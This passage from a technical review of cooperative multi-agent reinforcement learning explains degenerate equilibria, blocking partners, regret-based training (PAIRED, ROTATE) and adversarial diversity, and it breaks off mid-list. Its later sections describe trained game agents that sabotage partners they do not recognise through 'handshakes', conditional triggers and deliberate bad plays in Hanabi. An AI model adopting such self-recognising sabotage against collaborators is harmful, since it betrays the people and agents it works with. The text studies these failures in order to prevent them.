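# Degenerate equilibria in multi-agent reinforcement learning with adversarial or non-cooperative partners

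## Shared-reward games, unfamiliar partners and the Overcooked kitchen

In multi-agent reinforcement learning, a form of machine learning, several agents act in one environment and each adjusts its behaviour by trial and error to collect more of a numerical reward. Often the agents share a task and a reward, as when two robots carry a table or a program and a person cook together in a video game. An agent that will work with unfamiliar partners needs practice with difficult ones, which researchers can provide by training a second agent to make the first one fail. When the reward is shared, however, the second agent can prevent the task from being done at all. The reward then stays at its lowest value whatever the first agent tries, so the first agent has nothing to learn from. A pair of behaviours stuck in this way is called a degenerate equilibrium.

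### Policies, returns and equilibria

The usual model for such problems is the Markov game, or stochastic game. It has a set of states, a set of actions for each player, a rule that gives the probability of each next state from the current state and the players' joint action, and a reward function for each player. All players act at the same time. A player's policy assigns a probability to each action in each situation. The return is the sum of the rewards over a game, usually with a discount factor that shrinks later rewards. U(π, σ) is the expected return when the ego agent (the agent whose ability to work with others is being trained or tested) follows policy π and its partner follows policy σ. In a shared-reward game both players receive the same reward at every step, so U measures success for both of them.

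*Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (Lauffer, Shah and colleagues, 2025) defines a best response to σ as any policy π that maximizes U(π, σ). A Nash equilibrium is a pair of policies that are best responses to each other, so neither player gains by changing alone.

Wang, Nativi and colleagues (2025), in *ROTATE*, describe a task small enough to write out in full. Two agents each fetch one of two objects at the same moment, and they succeed only if the objects differ. With success worth 1 and failure worth 0, the shared payoffs are these:

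| | Partner fetches object 1 | Partner fetches object 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Ego agent fetches object 1** | 0 | 1 |
| **Ego agent fetches object 2** | 1 | 0 |

Both cells that hold a 1 are equilibria. In a third, worse equilibrium, each player tosses a coin. The ego agent then succeeds half the time whatever it does, so it gains nothing by changing its strategy alone, and the same is true of its partner. The pair can stay at an expected payoff of 1/2 although 1 is available, so reaching an equilibrium in a shared-reward game does not prove that the players have done well.

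### Partners never met in training

In self-play, an agent trains with copies of itself or with partners that learn alongside it. Researchers also call a test self-play when it pairs policies that trained together, and cross-play when it pairs policies that trained separately. Suppose two laboratories each train a team on the two-object task. In the first team, the ego agent settles on object 1 and its partner on object 2. In the second, the roles are reversed. Both teams score 1 in self-play. If the first team's ego agent then plays with the second team's partner, both reach for object 1 and score 0, a failure that nothing in either team's training could have revealed.

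Research on ad hoc teamwork and zero-shot coordination studies how agents work with unfamiliar partners. *The Overcooked Generalisation Challenge* (Ruhdorfer, Bortoletto and colleagues, 2024) traces ad hoc teamwork to Stone and colleagues (2010) and zero-shot coordination to Hu and colleagues (2020). Its tests of ad hoc teamwork pair agents with a varied pool of partners, some of them unskilled or brittle, and its tests of zero-shot coordination pair them with partners that also trained to work with strangers.

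Wang and colleagues formally define the aim of ad hoc teamwork as finding an ego policy π that maximises the average of U(π, σ) over partners σ from a pool the trainer does not know in advance. They assume that every partner in the pool is competent, meaning that some policy can reach a return of at least a given threshold K with it. Since the real pool is unknown, the trainer uses a substitute pool, and an agent that does well with the substitute may do badly in deployment.

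Sometimes no single policy is optimal with every partner. If one partner always fetches object 1 and another always fetches object 2, the ego agent does best by fetching object 2 with the first and object 1 with the second, so in a single round any policy falls short with at least one of them. Over a longer task the ego agent can observe its partner and adapt, so Wang and colleagues let its policy depend on the history of play.

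### The kitchen

Much of the experimental work on unfamiliar partners uses a simulated kitchen from *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019). The kitchen is a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked* in which two chefs move around a small grid and try to deliver as many onion soups as they can before time runs out.

Every soup requires the same steps. A chef takes an onion from a dispenser, which never runs out, and puts it in a pot. Once the pot holds three onions, the soup cooks for 20 time steps. A chef then fetches a dish, fills it at the pot and carries it to the serving station. The delivery gives both chefs 20 points, and the earlier steps earn none. At each time step a chef has six actions: moving in one of four directions, staying put, or "interact", whose effect depends on the tile the chef is facing. A chef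 can also put an item on a counter for the other to collect.

To speed up training, Carroll and colleagues gave the agents small extra rewards for intermediate steps, such as placing an onion in a pot, and reduced these to zero as training went on. Researchers still use both this practice and the original five kitchens. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026), for example, keeps those kitchens and the 20 points per soup, and during training adds 3 points for putting an ingredient in the pot, 3 for picking up a plate and 5 for picking up a finished soup.

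The chefs can block each other. If both try to enter the same tile in the same step, neither moves (*On the Utility of External Agent Intention Predictor for Human-AI Coordination*, 2024). Under the rules in *ToM2Vec* (2026), a chef that walks into a counter or the other chef stays in place and only turns to face the obstacle. How much this matters depends on the floor plan. The two plans below come from *Grid & Layouts*, a page in the documentation of CoGrid, a software library that reimplements the kitchens with small changes (its soups cook for 30 steps). O is an onion dispenser, U is a pot, = is a stack of plates, @ is the serving station, C is a counter, and blanks are floor.

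```
Cramped Room      Coordination Ring

CCUCC             CCCUC
O   O             C   U
C   C             = C C
C=C@C             O   C
                  CO@CC
```

Cramped Room has six floor tiles for two chefs, who can use the pot only from the tile directly below it. Coordination Ring has eight floor tiles around a central counter. Chefs can reach both pots only from the top right tile and both onion dispensers only from the bottom left tile, so a chef that stays on either tile can block the other from the pots or the onions. The trip between those two tiles takes four moves in either direction, so which way to go is purely a convention.

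The table shows what each chef can reach in the five kitchens and the difficulty Carroll and colleagues intended each kitchen to pose.

| Kitchen | What each chef can reach | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | Everything | Collisions in a very small space |
| Asymmetric Advantages | Onions, dishes and a serving station on its own side, and two pots between the sides | Taking the role that suits one's side: one is better placed for onions, the other for deliveries |
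| Coordination Ring | Everything | Getting past each other between the bottom left and top right corners |
| Forced Coordination | One chef has the onions and dishes, the other the pots and the serving station | Neither chef can serve a soup alone |
| Counter Circuit | Everything, by walking round a long central counter | Noticing that it is quicker to pass onions over the counter than to carry them round |

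Forced Coordination differs from the other four kitchens because it divides the work between the two chefs. *CausalPlan* (2025) includes planning prompts for a kitchen of this type, where the chef on the ingredient side has only two legal actions at the start of the game, picking up an onion and picking up a dish. That chef then has to put either item on a counter for the other chef. In the other four kitchens, one chef could in principle make soup alone if the other stays out of the way.

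### Why self-play succeeds at Go and fails in the kitchen

Agents that trained with other agents, often with past versions of themselves, have performed impressively against human experts at Go, Dota and StarCraft. Carroll and colleagues asked why the change from artificial to human opponents did not undo them, and proposed that the competitive nature of these games protects them. The definition of equilibrium makes the point precise. Let (π\*, σ\*) be an equilibrium and let the other player switch from σ\* to some unfamiliar policy σ. In a zero-sum game, where one player's gain is the other's loss, σ\* was the choice that hurt the ego agent most, and therefore

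U(π\*, σ) ≥ U(π\*, σ\*).

In a shared-reward game σ\* was the choice that helped most, and the inequality turns round:

U(π\*, σ) ≤ U(π\*, σ\*).

When a stranger departs from equilibrium, the ego agent does no worse than it planned in a competitive game and no better than it planned in a cooperative one. Carroll and colleagues illustrate this with two small decision trees. In the competitive tree, the agent plans for a payoff of 3 and gets 7 when the human errs. In the cooperative tree, it plans for 8 and gets 1, the worst outcome in the game.

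The two kinds of game also differ in what agents learn on the way to equilibrium. When a Go program trains against a copy of itself, the copy learns to exploit any weakness in the program's play, and the program keeps losing until it fixes the weakness. In Overcooked, both agents lose points when they run into a weakness, so training pushes both away from it. According to Lauffer and colleagues, self-play agents in cooperative games actively avoid each other's weaknesses, which makes them brittle.

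The historical evidence for this comes from the experiment for which Carroll and colleagues built the kitchen. They recorded pairs of people playing about 16 games per kitchen, then fitted a separate model of human behaviour to each half of the recordings. They used one model as a training partner and the other as a stand-in for a human at test time. They compared agents trained by self-play, agents from population-based training (in which a group of agents train with one another and copies of the best replace the worst) and agents trained with the first human model. Over games of 400 steps, the self-play and population-based agents scored very well with their own partners. With the stand-in, they struggled to match a program that only imitated people, while the agent trained with the human model did far better.

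Sixty people then played all five kitchens, each paired with one kind of agent. The agent that had trained with the human model beat both rivals in three kitchens and roughly equalled the better of them in the other two. Its advantage across all kitchens was statistically significant but smaller than in simulation. Carroll and colleagues guess that people adapt to an agent's habits, which the stand-in could not do. In Coordination Ring, for example, the self-play agents moved in only one direction for each part of the job and kept colliding with people until the people gave way. In Asymmetric Advantages, they used only the top pot and waited there for a soup while the human was filling the bottom one.

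The experiment does not fully explain why training with a human model helped. The human models were poor in Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit, and an imitation of a person also acts more randomly than a self-play agent, so it may have helped by leading its partner into a wider range of situations. Carroll and colleagues thought this unlikely because population-based training and a planning program showed the same weakness, but they acknowledged that training across enough different situations might recover most of the lost performance. Under either explanation, the problem is the narrow experience that self-play provides.

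Later measurements show the same gap with artificial partners. Ruhdorfer and colleagues trained an agent on all five kitchens at once, then paired it in each kitchen with a pool of 24 partners that had trained separately under a method that rewards variety. Its average returns were:

| Kitchen | Self-play | With unfamiliar partners | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 201.6 | 138.1 | 69% |
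| Asymmetric Advantages | 242.4 | 135.1 | 56% |
| Coordination Ring | 293.0 | 67.9 | 23% |
| Forced Coordination | 205.0 | 56.1 | 27% |
| Counter Circuit | 142.0 | 39.3 | 28% |

Weak partners explain some of the drop in return. The pool includes versions saved early in training, at 10 and 50 per cent of their eventual return, and in Forced Coordination a weak chef on either side limits what the pair can deliver. Partner weakness is a less convincing explanation in Coordination Ring, where a skilled chef can reach everything it needs. The agent lost more than three quarters of its return there, more likely because the chefs got in each other's way.

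### Looking for the partners that cause trouble

If self-play steers round an agent's weaknesses and a population of partners can share the same blind spots, a trainer might search for the bad cases directly. Adversarial training does this. In the form that Lauffer and colleagues take from Gleave and colleagues (2019), the two players have opposite objectives:

- the adversary chooses σ to minimise U(π, σ);
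- the ego agent chooses π to maximise U(π, σ).

In a zero-sum game, the players already have these objectives. The adversary looks for a flaw, and the ego agent loses points through it and so has a reason to repair it. The method appeals to people who work on cooperation because an adversary in Coordination Ring, for example, would soon find that its partner can only cope with clockwise traffic, and would walk the other way until the partner learned to deal with it. But the two chefs share a reward, so the adversary also loses every point it takes from its partner, and its training objective rewards what Lauffer and colleagues call self-sabotage. The adversary can lower the score by walking the other way, but also by preventing every soup delivery.

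## What makes an equilibrium degenerate

A game with six payoffs is enough to show both things an adversary can do with a shared reward. Lauffer and colleagues give the ego agent two actions, A and B, and its partner three actions, C, D and E. Each entry is the reward that both players receive:

| | Partner plays C | Partner plays D | Partner plays E |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ego agent plays A** | 1 | 0 | −1 |
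| **Ego agent plays B** | 0 | 1 | −1 |

A goes with C and B goes with D, so the first two columns are the two-object task with new labels. In column E, both players lose 1 whatever the ego agent does, much as a chef can block every soup delivery by standing in the way.

If the adversary had only C and D, it would play whichever one did not match the ego agent's more frequent action, and the ego agent would learn to be less predictable. But the adversary can also play E. When the ego agent plays A with probability p, its expected reward is p against C, 1 − p against D and −1 against E. Since −1 is the lowest of these for every p, an adversary that minimises the ego agent's return always plays E. The ego agent then gets −1 whatever it does, so every ego policy is a best response. Always playing A, always playing B and tossing a coin are therefore all equilibrium policies under these training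 objectives.

### How the learning signal disappears

Many reinforcement learning agents improve by following a gradient: they estimate how the expected return would change if they altered their policy slightly, and move in the direction that raises it. In the three-column game the ego agent's expected payoff is

U = p·P(C) + (1 − p)·P(D) − P(E),

where P(C), P(D) and P(E) are the probabilities of the partner's actions. The derivative with respect to p is

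dU/dp = P(C) − P(D).

P(E) cancels out of the derivative because E yields the same return under A as under B. It still limits the derivative's size, since P(C) and P(D) sum to 1 − P(E) and their difference cannot exceed that amount.

| P(E) | Largest possible derivative | Highest payoff the ego agent can reach |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | −0.8 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | −0.98 |
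| 1 | 0 | −1 |

The figures for P(E) = 0.99 are a best case for the learner, because they assume that the partner puts the remaining 1 per cent of probability on a single action. If it plays C with probability 0.006 and D with probability 0.004, the derivative is 0.002, and a complete switch from B to A raises the expected payoff only from −0.986 to −0.984. An agent that learns from sampled games can detect that difference in only about one round in every hundred, because in the other 99 it receives −1 for either action.

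The adversary's incentive to keep blocking stays strong even as the ego agent's signal fades. Each unit of probability the adversary moves from C to E lowers the shared reward by 1 + p, and each unit it moves from D to E lowers the reward by 2 − p. Both reductions are at least 1 whatever the ego agent does.

### A definition

Let m be the lowest payoff in a game. An equilibrium (π, σ) is degenerate if, for some small number ε,

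U(π′, σ) ≤ m + ε for every ego policy π′.

Since no payoff lies below m, all ego policies then earn within ε of one another, so the ego agent can gain at most ε by changing its policy. When ε is zero, σ is a blocker, a partner policy that holds the payoff at the minimum m against every ego policy, though some games have no blocker.

An equilibrium can be flat without being degenerate. The coin-tossing equilibrium of the two-object task is one example, since its expected return is 1/2 and the game's minimum is 0. It is also fragile, because if the partner slightly favours object 1, the ego agent does better by fetching object 2, which gives the partner a reason to favour object 1 more.

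A low payoff is not enough for degeneracy either. Without column E, an ego agent that plays A against D earns 0, the lowest payoff left in the game, but it can earn 1 by switching to B. Adversarial training is meant to supply partners like this, against which the ego agent does badly but can do better by changing its action.

### Equilibria of the training game and of the real game

Always playing A against E is an equilibrium only of the training game, the game that the training objectives define. In the real game, the partner would gain 2 by switching from E to C. E is worse for the partner than C or D whatever the ego agent does, so no equilibrium of the real game includes E.

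Lauffer and colleagues define self-sabotage by this mismatch. A training objective can differ from the incentives in the underlying game, and an agent sabotages itself when the training leads it to act against its own incentive there. The definition does not mention the ego agent's learning, and self-sabotage can leave that learning intact, as another of their cooperative games shows:

| | Partner plays C | Partner plays D | Partner plays E |
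|---|---|---|---|
| **Ego agent plays A** | 0.9 | 0 | 1 |
| **Ego agent plays B** | 0 | 0.9 | 1 |

A sensible partner would always play E and collect 1. Under adversarial training, the partner avoids E and oscillates between C and D, trying to catch the ego agent in the wrong row. The partner sabotages its own reward, but the pair has not fallen into a degenerate equilibrium because the ego agent can still respond. An even mixture of A and B secures 0.45, while either action alone secures 0.

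The reverse also happens. Imagine two chefs in Forced Coordination who both refuse to work, each trained on nothing but the real score. They score 0, and if one of them alone starts working they still score 0, because in that kitchen neither can serve a soup without the other. In Cramped Room mere idleness would not be enough, since one chef can cook around an idle colleague. But if one stands below the pot and the other in front of the plates, and neither ever moves, then neither can rescue the score alone. These are degenerate equilibria of the real game. (The prisoner's dilemma also leaves both players with a poor result that neither can improve alone, but there each player gains by betraying the other, which a shared reward rules out.)

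The kind of equilibrium the agents are in matters a good deal for training. In a simplified version of the refusing chefs, the ego agent works with probability p, its partner works with probability q, and the pair earns 1 if both work. The expected payoff is pq, so the ego agent's derivative is q and its partner's is p, and both are zero when nobody works. If each chef experiments with working 1 per cent of the time, both derivatives become 0.01 and training pushes both chefs towards more work. As one chef works more, the other's derivative grows. Learning may still be very slow, especially where a reward arrives only after a long sequence of correct steps. An adversary's derivative has the opposite sign, so training pushes it back towards refusal whenever it experiments.

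The extra rewards for intermediate steps that Carroll and colleagues used in the kitchen can help the refusing chefs, because the chefs then receive some reward for putting an onion in the pot, before anyone serves a soup. These rewards help less against an adversary. They may teach the ego agent to carry onions while the plates are out of reach, but once the trainer has reduced the extra rewards to zero, the agent again receives nothing in a blocked kitchen.

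### Settling for an inferior equilibrium

Agents in shared-reward games often end up with less than they could have earned, usually for a reason unrelated to blocking. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, works through an example with three actions for each player:

| | Partner plays 0 | Partner plays 1 | Partner plays 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ego agent plays 0** | 10 | −20 | 0 |
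| **Ego agent plays 1** | −20 | 6 | 0 |
| **Ego agent plays 2** | 0 | 0 | 4 |

The three matching pairs are equilibria, worth 10, 6 and 4. Suppose both players are new to the game and start by choosing actions at random. The ego agent then averages −3.33 from action 0, −4.67 from action 1 and 1.33 from action 2, so it moves to action 2. Its partner does the same for the same reason, and they settle on the equilibrium worth 4.

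If the partner plays action 0 with probability q and divides the remaining probability evenly among the other actions, the ego agent expects 20q − 10 from action 0 and 2 − 2q from action 2. Action 0 is therefore better only when q exceeds 6/11, or about 55 per cent. A partner with the same expected payoffs has no reason to choose action 0 first.

Relative overgeneralisation occurs when agents prefer an inferior policy because its individual actions look better in the absence of coordination. *Mitigating Relative Over-Generalization in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes this problem and traces the idea to work on cooperative evolutionary algorithms. Claus and Boutilier were already studying the general problem in the 1990s, examining how the structure of a cooperative game and the way agents explore it determine whether they reach an optimal or a suboptimal equilibrium.

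More training does not always fix a degenerate equilibrium. Garrido-Merchán also analyses a stag hunt, in which two hunters earn 4 each if they hunt a stag together, a hare hunter always earns 3, and a lone stag hunter earns 1. The hunters revise their choices one at a time, usually picking the better action but sometimes making a mistake. When mistakes are frequent, both hunt the stag 26 per cent of the time and both hunt hares 43 per cent of the time. As mistakes become rarer, the time they both spend hunting hares rises to 85 per cent and then to almost 100 per cent. Hunting hares is safer if the other hunter errs, so the pair settles on it, although both would earn more by hunting the stag together.

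These failures differ from a degenerate equilibrium in what the ego agent can observe. A blocker's partner receives no signal, whereas a player at the equilibrium worth 4 loses 4 by trying anything else and so receives a clear signal to stay put. That signal rewards competent play with the current partner, though it is misleading about what the pair could achieve together.

An adversary could not create a degenerate equilibrium in the 10-6-4 game, because action 2 never yields less than 0, while the lowest payoff in the game is −20. The ego agent would still learn from adversarial training, but it would learn the overcautious policy of always playing action 2.

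### Optimistic learners

Several remedies for relative overgeneralisation change how an agent learns from results that are worse than it expected. They build on Q-learning, in which an agent keeps an estimate, Q, of the return from each action and moves it towards each result it observes. An ordinary learner's estimate ends up close to the average of all results, including those that were worse because its partner was exploring.

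Lauer and Riedmiller (2000) proposed optimistic learners in *An Algorithm for Distributed Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems*. According to *SCC-rFMQ Learning in Cooperative Markov Games with Continuous Actions* (2018), these agents ignore penalties, updating their estimate for an action only when the new value is higher. In the 10-6-4 game, the estimates rise to 10, 6 and 4, and both players choose action 0. The method finds optimal policies in deterministic games but can fail when rewards are random. For example, if an action gave a reward of 14 one time in ten and 0 otherwise, an optimistic learner would value it at 14, although its average reward is 1.4.

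Matignon, Laurent and Le Fort-Piat (2007), in *Hysteretic Q-Learning*, suggested a compromise with two learning rates, a larger rate α for results above the current estimate and a smaller rate β for results below it. The estimate settles where the upward and downward corrections balance. If α is ten times β and the partner chooses at random, the estimate for action 0 satisfies

10 × (10 − Q) = (Q − 0) + (Q + 20),

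which gives Q = 6.67. The same calculation gives 3.33 for each of the other actions, so the hysteretic learner picks action 0. In this game the ranking changes in favour of action 0 once α exceeds about 3.3 times β. Random rewards still cause trouble: *Lenient Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017) reports that hysteretic learners do well in deterministic settings but tend to fall short when rewards are stochastic, a weakness that earlier work attributes to the way β interacts with the other agents' exploration.

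Lenient learners start out optimistic and gradually become ordinary averaging learners. *Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems Using Cognitive and Machine Models* (2023) explains that no agent knows the best joint action at the start, so each should disregard the others' early mistakes. *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a version in which each action has a temperature T, and the agent ignores a disappointing result with probability 1 − e^(−KT), where K is a constant. After each update, the agent multiplies T by a number slightly below 1. With K = 2, a starting temperature of 1 and a multiplier of 0.99, it ignores 86 per cent of disappointing results at first, 52 per cent after 100 updates and 9 per cent after 300. If all goes well, both players have moved to action 0 by then, and its true average has risen close to 10.

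*Negative Update Intervals in Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2018) tested hysteretic and lenient agents in a small grid world where two firefighters must coordinate to put out a fire while civilians wander into their way. The lenient agents had trouble timing the switch from leniency to averaging. Random rewards misled them while they stayed lenient, and they fell back into relative overgeneralisation once they started averaging. In one of the two layouts, the learners mostly found the better joint policies anyway, apparently because they could watch each other at the moments that decided the outcome.

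All three methods rely on the assumption that the partner will choose the action that fits best, which Lauer and Riedmiller's learners make explicitly. In a team that is still learning, this is often a good prediction, and acting on it helps make it true, but it is false for an adversary. The table compares the learners' estimates with a randomly exploring partner in the 10-6-4 game and with a partner that always plays E in the three-column game. The optimist starts from a very low estimate in both cases.

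| Learner | Action 0 | Action 1 | Action 2 | A against E | B against E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging | −3.33 | −4.67 | 1.33 | −1 | −1 |
| Hysteretic (α = 10β) | 6.67 | 3.33 | 3.33 | −1 | −1 |
| Optimistic | 10 | 6 | 4 | −1 | −1 |

Optimistic learners give more weight to high rewards, but a blocker prevents them from getting any. If the partner played C and D for a while before it discovered E, an optimistic learner may still have a recorded reward of 1 for both A and B. This doesn't help it choose between them, and either choice now yields −1. A lenient learner ignores low rewards at first, but its estimates for both actions eventually fall to −1 as its leniency runs out.

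*Independent reinforcement learners in cooperative Markov games*, a survey by Matignon et al., identifies five obstacles to coordination, including randomness, other agents' exploration and the choice among several equilibria. All five arise in teams whose members are rewarded when the task succeeds, so remedies for them offer little against a partner rewarded when it fails.

### Whether a blocked agent becomes robust

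A defender of adversarial training might answer that low scores during training are not a concern, because practising with the worst possible partner should make the ego agent robust. This argument assumes that adversarial training leads to a policy with the highest guaranteed payoff (the most a player can secure whatever the partner does), and that such a policy copes better with difficult partners than other policies do.

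The first premise holds at equilibrium because the opposed objectives make the training game zero-sum, and every equilibrium policy in a two-player zero-sum game secures the highest guaranteed payoff. The second premise fails when a blocker exists. In the three-column game, every policy guarantees −1, so even the worst policies tie for the highest guarantee. Against partners that use only C and D, an agent that always plays A is guaranteed only 0, while one that tosses a coin is guaranteed 1/2. Both get −1 against E, so training against E gives no reason to prefer either one. Such training also cannot improve the agent's payoff against a partner that really does play E, because no policy does better than −1 against that partner.

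The ego agent could still learn something useful before the adversary settles on E. How much depends on how fast the two players learn. Suppose each player changes the log-odds between any two of its actions at a rate equal to the difference in their training payoffs. The adversary starts with C, D and E equally likely, and the ego agent starts by playing A 90 per cent of the time, or at odds of 9 to 1. Robustness to C and D would require even odds. The adversary responds by playing D more than C, which pushes the ego agent towards B, as it should. But the adversary's payoff from E is always at least 1 higher than from D, so the odds of D against E shrink at least as fast as e^(−t), where t is training time. Over unlimited time, the total push on the ego agent's log-odds is less than ln 2. Its odds of playing A therefore fall by less than half, and it still plays A at least 81 per cent of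 the time when learning has stopped.

In larger systems the agent may also get worse. Lauffer and colleagues' plain adversarial training ended with a reward of 0 in a coin-collecting game. In their Overcooked runs, they add a small bonus for randomness to encourage exploration. The reward ordinarily outweighs this bonus, but against a blocker the reward has no gradient, so only the bonus would change the policy. It would push a chef that could once make soup towards choosing its six actions at random.

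## Training on regret, and partners that sabotage conditionally

An adversary that is paid for the ego agent's low return gets the same pay whether or not a better return was possible. Regret leaves out the part of a poor result that nobody could have avoided. The regret of an ego policy π with a partner σ is the best return possible with σ minus the return that π gets:

R(π, σ) = max U(π′, σ) − U(π, σ),

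where the maximum runs over all ego policies π′. Every policy gets the same minimum return against a blocker, so a blocker's regret is zero. In the three-column game, with an ego agent that plays A with probability p, the regrets are these:

| Partner | Best possible return | Ego agent's return | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always C | 1 | p | 1 − p |
| Always D | 1 | 1 − p | p |
| Always E | −1 | −1 | 0 |

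An adversary that maximises regret gains nothing from playing E. It plays C or D, whichever the ego agent handles worse, so the ego agent's worst-case regret is the larger of p and 1 − p. This is smallest, at 0.5, when p = 1/2. The minimax-regret policy, which minimises worst-case regret, therefore mixes A and B equally. Plain adversarial training failed to produce this robust behaviour.

This works only if the adversary commits to an action before each game. A partner that tosses a coin between C and D produces zero regret, because no ego policy can expect more than 1/2 against it. At equilibrium the adversary draws "always C" or "always D" at random for each game, and regret is measured against the best response to the one it drew.

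Training on regret changes only the partner's objective. The best possible return with a given partner does not depend on what the ego agent does, so, as Wang and colleagues point out, an ego agent that minimises its regret is still maximising its return.

### PAIRED and unsolvable mazes

*Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020) uses regret to generate training levels rather than partners. The aim was to train an agent that could find its way through unfamiliar mazes. Placing the blocks at random rarely produces anything like a wall. An adversary that places them to minimise the agent's reward seals off the goal, so the agent learns nothing.

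Their method, PAIRED (Protagonist Antagonist Induced Regret Environment Design), trains an adversary, an antagonist and a protagonist, which is the agent the trainer cares about. In each round, the adversary builds a maze, and the protagonist and antagonist each attempt it several times. The estimated regret is the antagonist's best result minus the protagonist's average. The adversary and the antagonist learn to raise this estimate, and the protagonist learns to lower it. Neither agent can score in a sealed maze, so the regret is zero and the adversary gains nothing by building one. Once the protagonist can solve the easy mazes, the adversary has to find harder ones that the antagonist can still solve.

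The estimate is rough, and can be positive even when the two agents are equally good. If both solve a maze half the time and each makes four attempts, the antagonist's best result averages 15/16 and the protagonist's average is 1/2, so the estimated regret is about 0.44. But the estimate is still zero for an unsolvable maze, as the method requires. PAIRED agents learned more complex behaviour than agents trained on random or minimax levels, and did better in new environments.

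Dennis and colleagues trace minimax regret to the decision theorist Savage, and prove that the minimax-regret policy succeeds on every level where success is possible, provided some policy does. The proof assumes that every outcome is either a success or a failure, and that the gap between the worst success and the best failure is wider than the range of rewards within either class. A policy that fails on a solvable level then has a regret at least as large as the gap, while a policy that succeeds on every solvable level has a regret no larger than the range within a class. When an agent must cooperate with strangers, there is often no policy that always succeeds where success is possible. In the two-object task, for example, no single policy succeeds with every partner.

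### A partner in place of the maze

The obvious next step is to let the adversary control a partner instead of a maze. Wang and colleagues give a small shared-reward game in which this goes wrong:

| | Partner plays X | Partner plays Y |
|---|---|---|
| **Ego agent plays A** | 5 | 1 |
| **Ego agent plays B** | 5 | 0 |

The ego agent has no regret against X, because A and B are equally good against it. Its regret against Y is 1 − p, where p is again the probability that it plays A. An adversary that maximises regret therefore plays Y unless the ego agent always plays A. Y also gives the lowest return whatever the ego agent does. Compared with X, it lowers the pair's reward by at least 4 points and raises regret by at most 1 point.

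This is not a degenerate equilibrium. Y gives a higher return under A than under B, so the ego agent learns to play A, and its regret is then zero with either partner action. However, this training makes poor use of time, because the ego agent practises with an incompetent partner. It is unlikely to meet such a partner in deployment, since any competent one can reach 5.

Longer games allow a worse form of sabotage, one that depends on the ego agent's earlier moves. Wang and colleagues built a game of up to five rounds in which each player chooses H, T or S. Matching on H or on T scores 1, a mismatch between H and T scores 0, and an S from either player scores −1 and ends the game. A steady partner plays H in every round. A trigger partner does the same unless the ego agent opens with T, in which case it plays S in round 2. The ego agent's best response to either partner earns the full 5 points.

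Suppose an ego agent opens at random and then copies the partner's last move. With the steady partner it scores 5 or 4, for an average of 4.5 and a regret of 0.5. With the trigger partner it scores 5 or −1, for an average of 2 and a regret of 3. The trigger raises regret because it lowers the ego agent's average score without affecting the best response, which never opens with T. Training on regret thus rewards conditional sabotage, in which a partner cooperates with a player it recognises and sabotages anyone else.

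The ego agent learns little from a trigger partner. After a wrong opening move, the agent scores −1 whatever it does in round 2, so it never learns that copying would have helped with a steady partner. It can learn to open with H, but the adversary can then supply a trigger partner that requires T. Against an even mixture of the two trigger partners, either opening averages 2.

Wang and colleagues trained partners in this game to maximise regret measured from the first round. The last partner this training produced played S with near certainty after more than a third of the 341 possible histories in which the game is still running. Under the per-state version of regret that ROTATE uses, the probability of S was close to zero everywhere.

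In the maze version of PAIRED, the adversary could not treat the protagonist and the antagonist differently, because it placed the blocks before either agent moved and both walked through the same maze. A partner can, because it chooses its actions during the game. Lauffer and colleagues warn that a partner trained with PAIRED can learn to sabotage the protagonist's games. They blame self-sabotage for PAIRED's poor result in a coin-collecting game, where its protagonist ended training at 0.13, compared with 0.98 for self-play agents.

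### Adversarial diversity

Conditional sabotage had already appeared in research on how to build a varied pool of partners. Making policies act differently is not enough for this. Two Overcooked teams can divide the work identically and only walk different routes, and Sarkar, Shih and Sadigh (2023), in *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration*, argue that a measure based on actions would wrongly count them as different. Adversarial diversity looks at incompatibility instead. It trains each new team to score well in self-play and badly in cross-play with the teams already in the pool. In one common form, a new team i maximises

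U(i, i) − α × max U(i, j),

where U(i, i) is its self-play return, U(i, j) is its return with an existing team j, the maximum picks out the most compatible existing team, and α is the weight on cross-play. With α = 1 this is the regret of an ego agent from team j with a partner from team i, as long as each member of team i plays a best response to the other.

The method does find strategies that action-based measures miss. In a game that Sarkar and colleagues call Blind Bandits, two players repeatedly go left or right without seeing each other's moves. Many compatible sequences of moves lead to one reward, S, but only one convention leads to the other reward, G. An action-based method tended to collect several versions of the S convention. Under adversarial diversity with α = 1, a second S team scores S − S = 0 while a G team keeps its full reward, so the second team reliably converged on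 G.

Low cross-play returns can also come from sabotage. Sarkar and colleagues give an example from Overcooked in which one chef puts a plate down in an odd place. Its teammate knows to pick the plate up, while a stranger keeps fetching onions. If the plate has not moved, the chef ruins the game. They call such a signal a handshake. It barely lowers returns in self-play, and two teams that make soup in almost the same way can use it to look completely incompatible.

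### Sabotage in Hanabi

In *Adversarial Diversity in Hanabi*, Cui, Lupu and colleagues (2023) counted acts of sabotage in Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see each other's cards but not their own. The team must build a stack in each of five colours, in order from 1 to 5. Players can tell each other about colours or ranks only through hints, and they have a limited supply to use. The team loses one of its three lives when someone plays a card that does not fit. Losing all three ends the game with a score of 0, and a perfect game scores 25.

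As a baseline, Cui and colleagues used a simple form of adversarial diversity. Each agent played three quarters of its training games with itself for the normal reward, and a quarter with a fixed existing agent, the "repulser", for the reward with its sign reversed. They trained three such agents against each of four repulsers. With their repulsers, the agents scored almost exactly 0. They deliberately played cards that the hints had already shown to be unplayable, on average 1.1 to 2.4 times per game depending on the repulser. A well-behaved agent playing with itself did this about 0.06 times per game, through mistakes and gambles. With other agents they had not trained with, the baseline agents made 1.6 such plays per game, which suggests that they had learned to recognise themselves and sabotage everyone else.

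### Reinterpreting the past

Cui and colleagues' repair, ADVERSITY, makes it impossible for the agent to tell from the history of play whether the next reward will count for or against it. It builds on off-belief learning, a method by Hu and colleagues that trains agents on imagined continuations of a game. At each turn, training goes through these steps:

1. The agent looks at the history so far and chooses an action.
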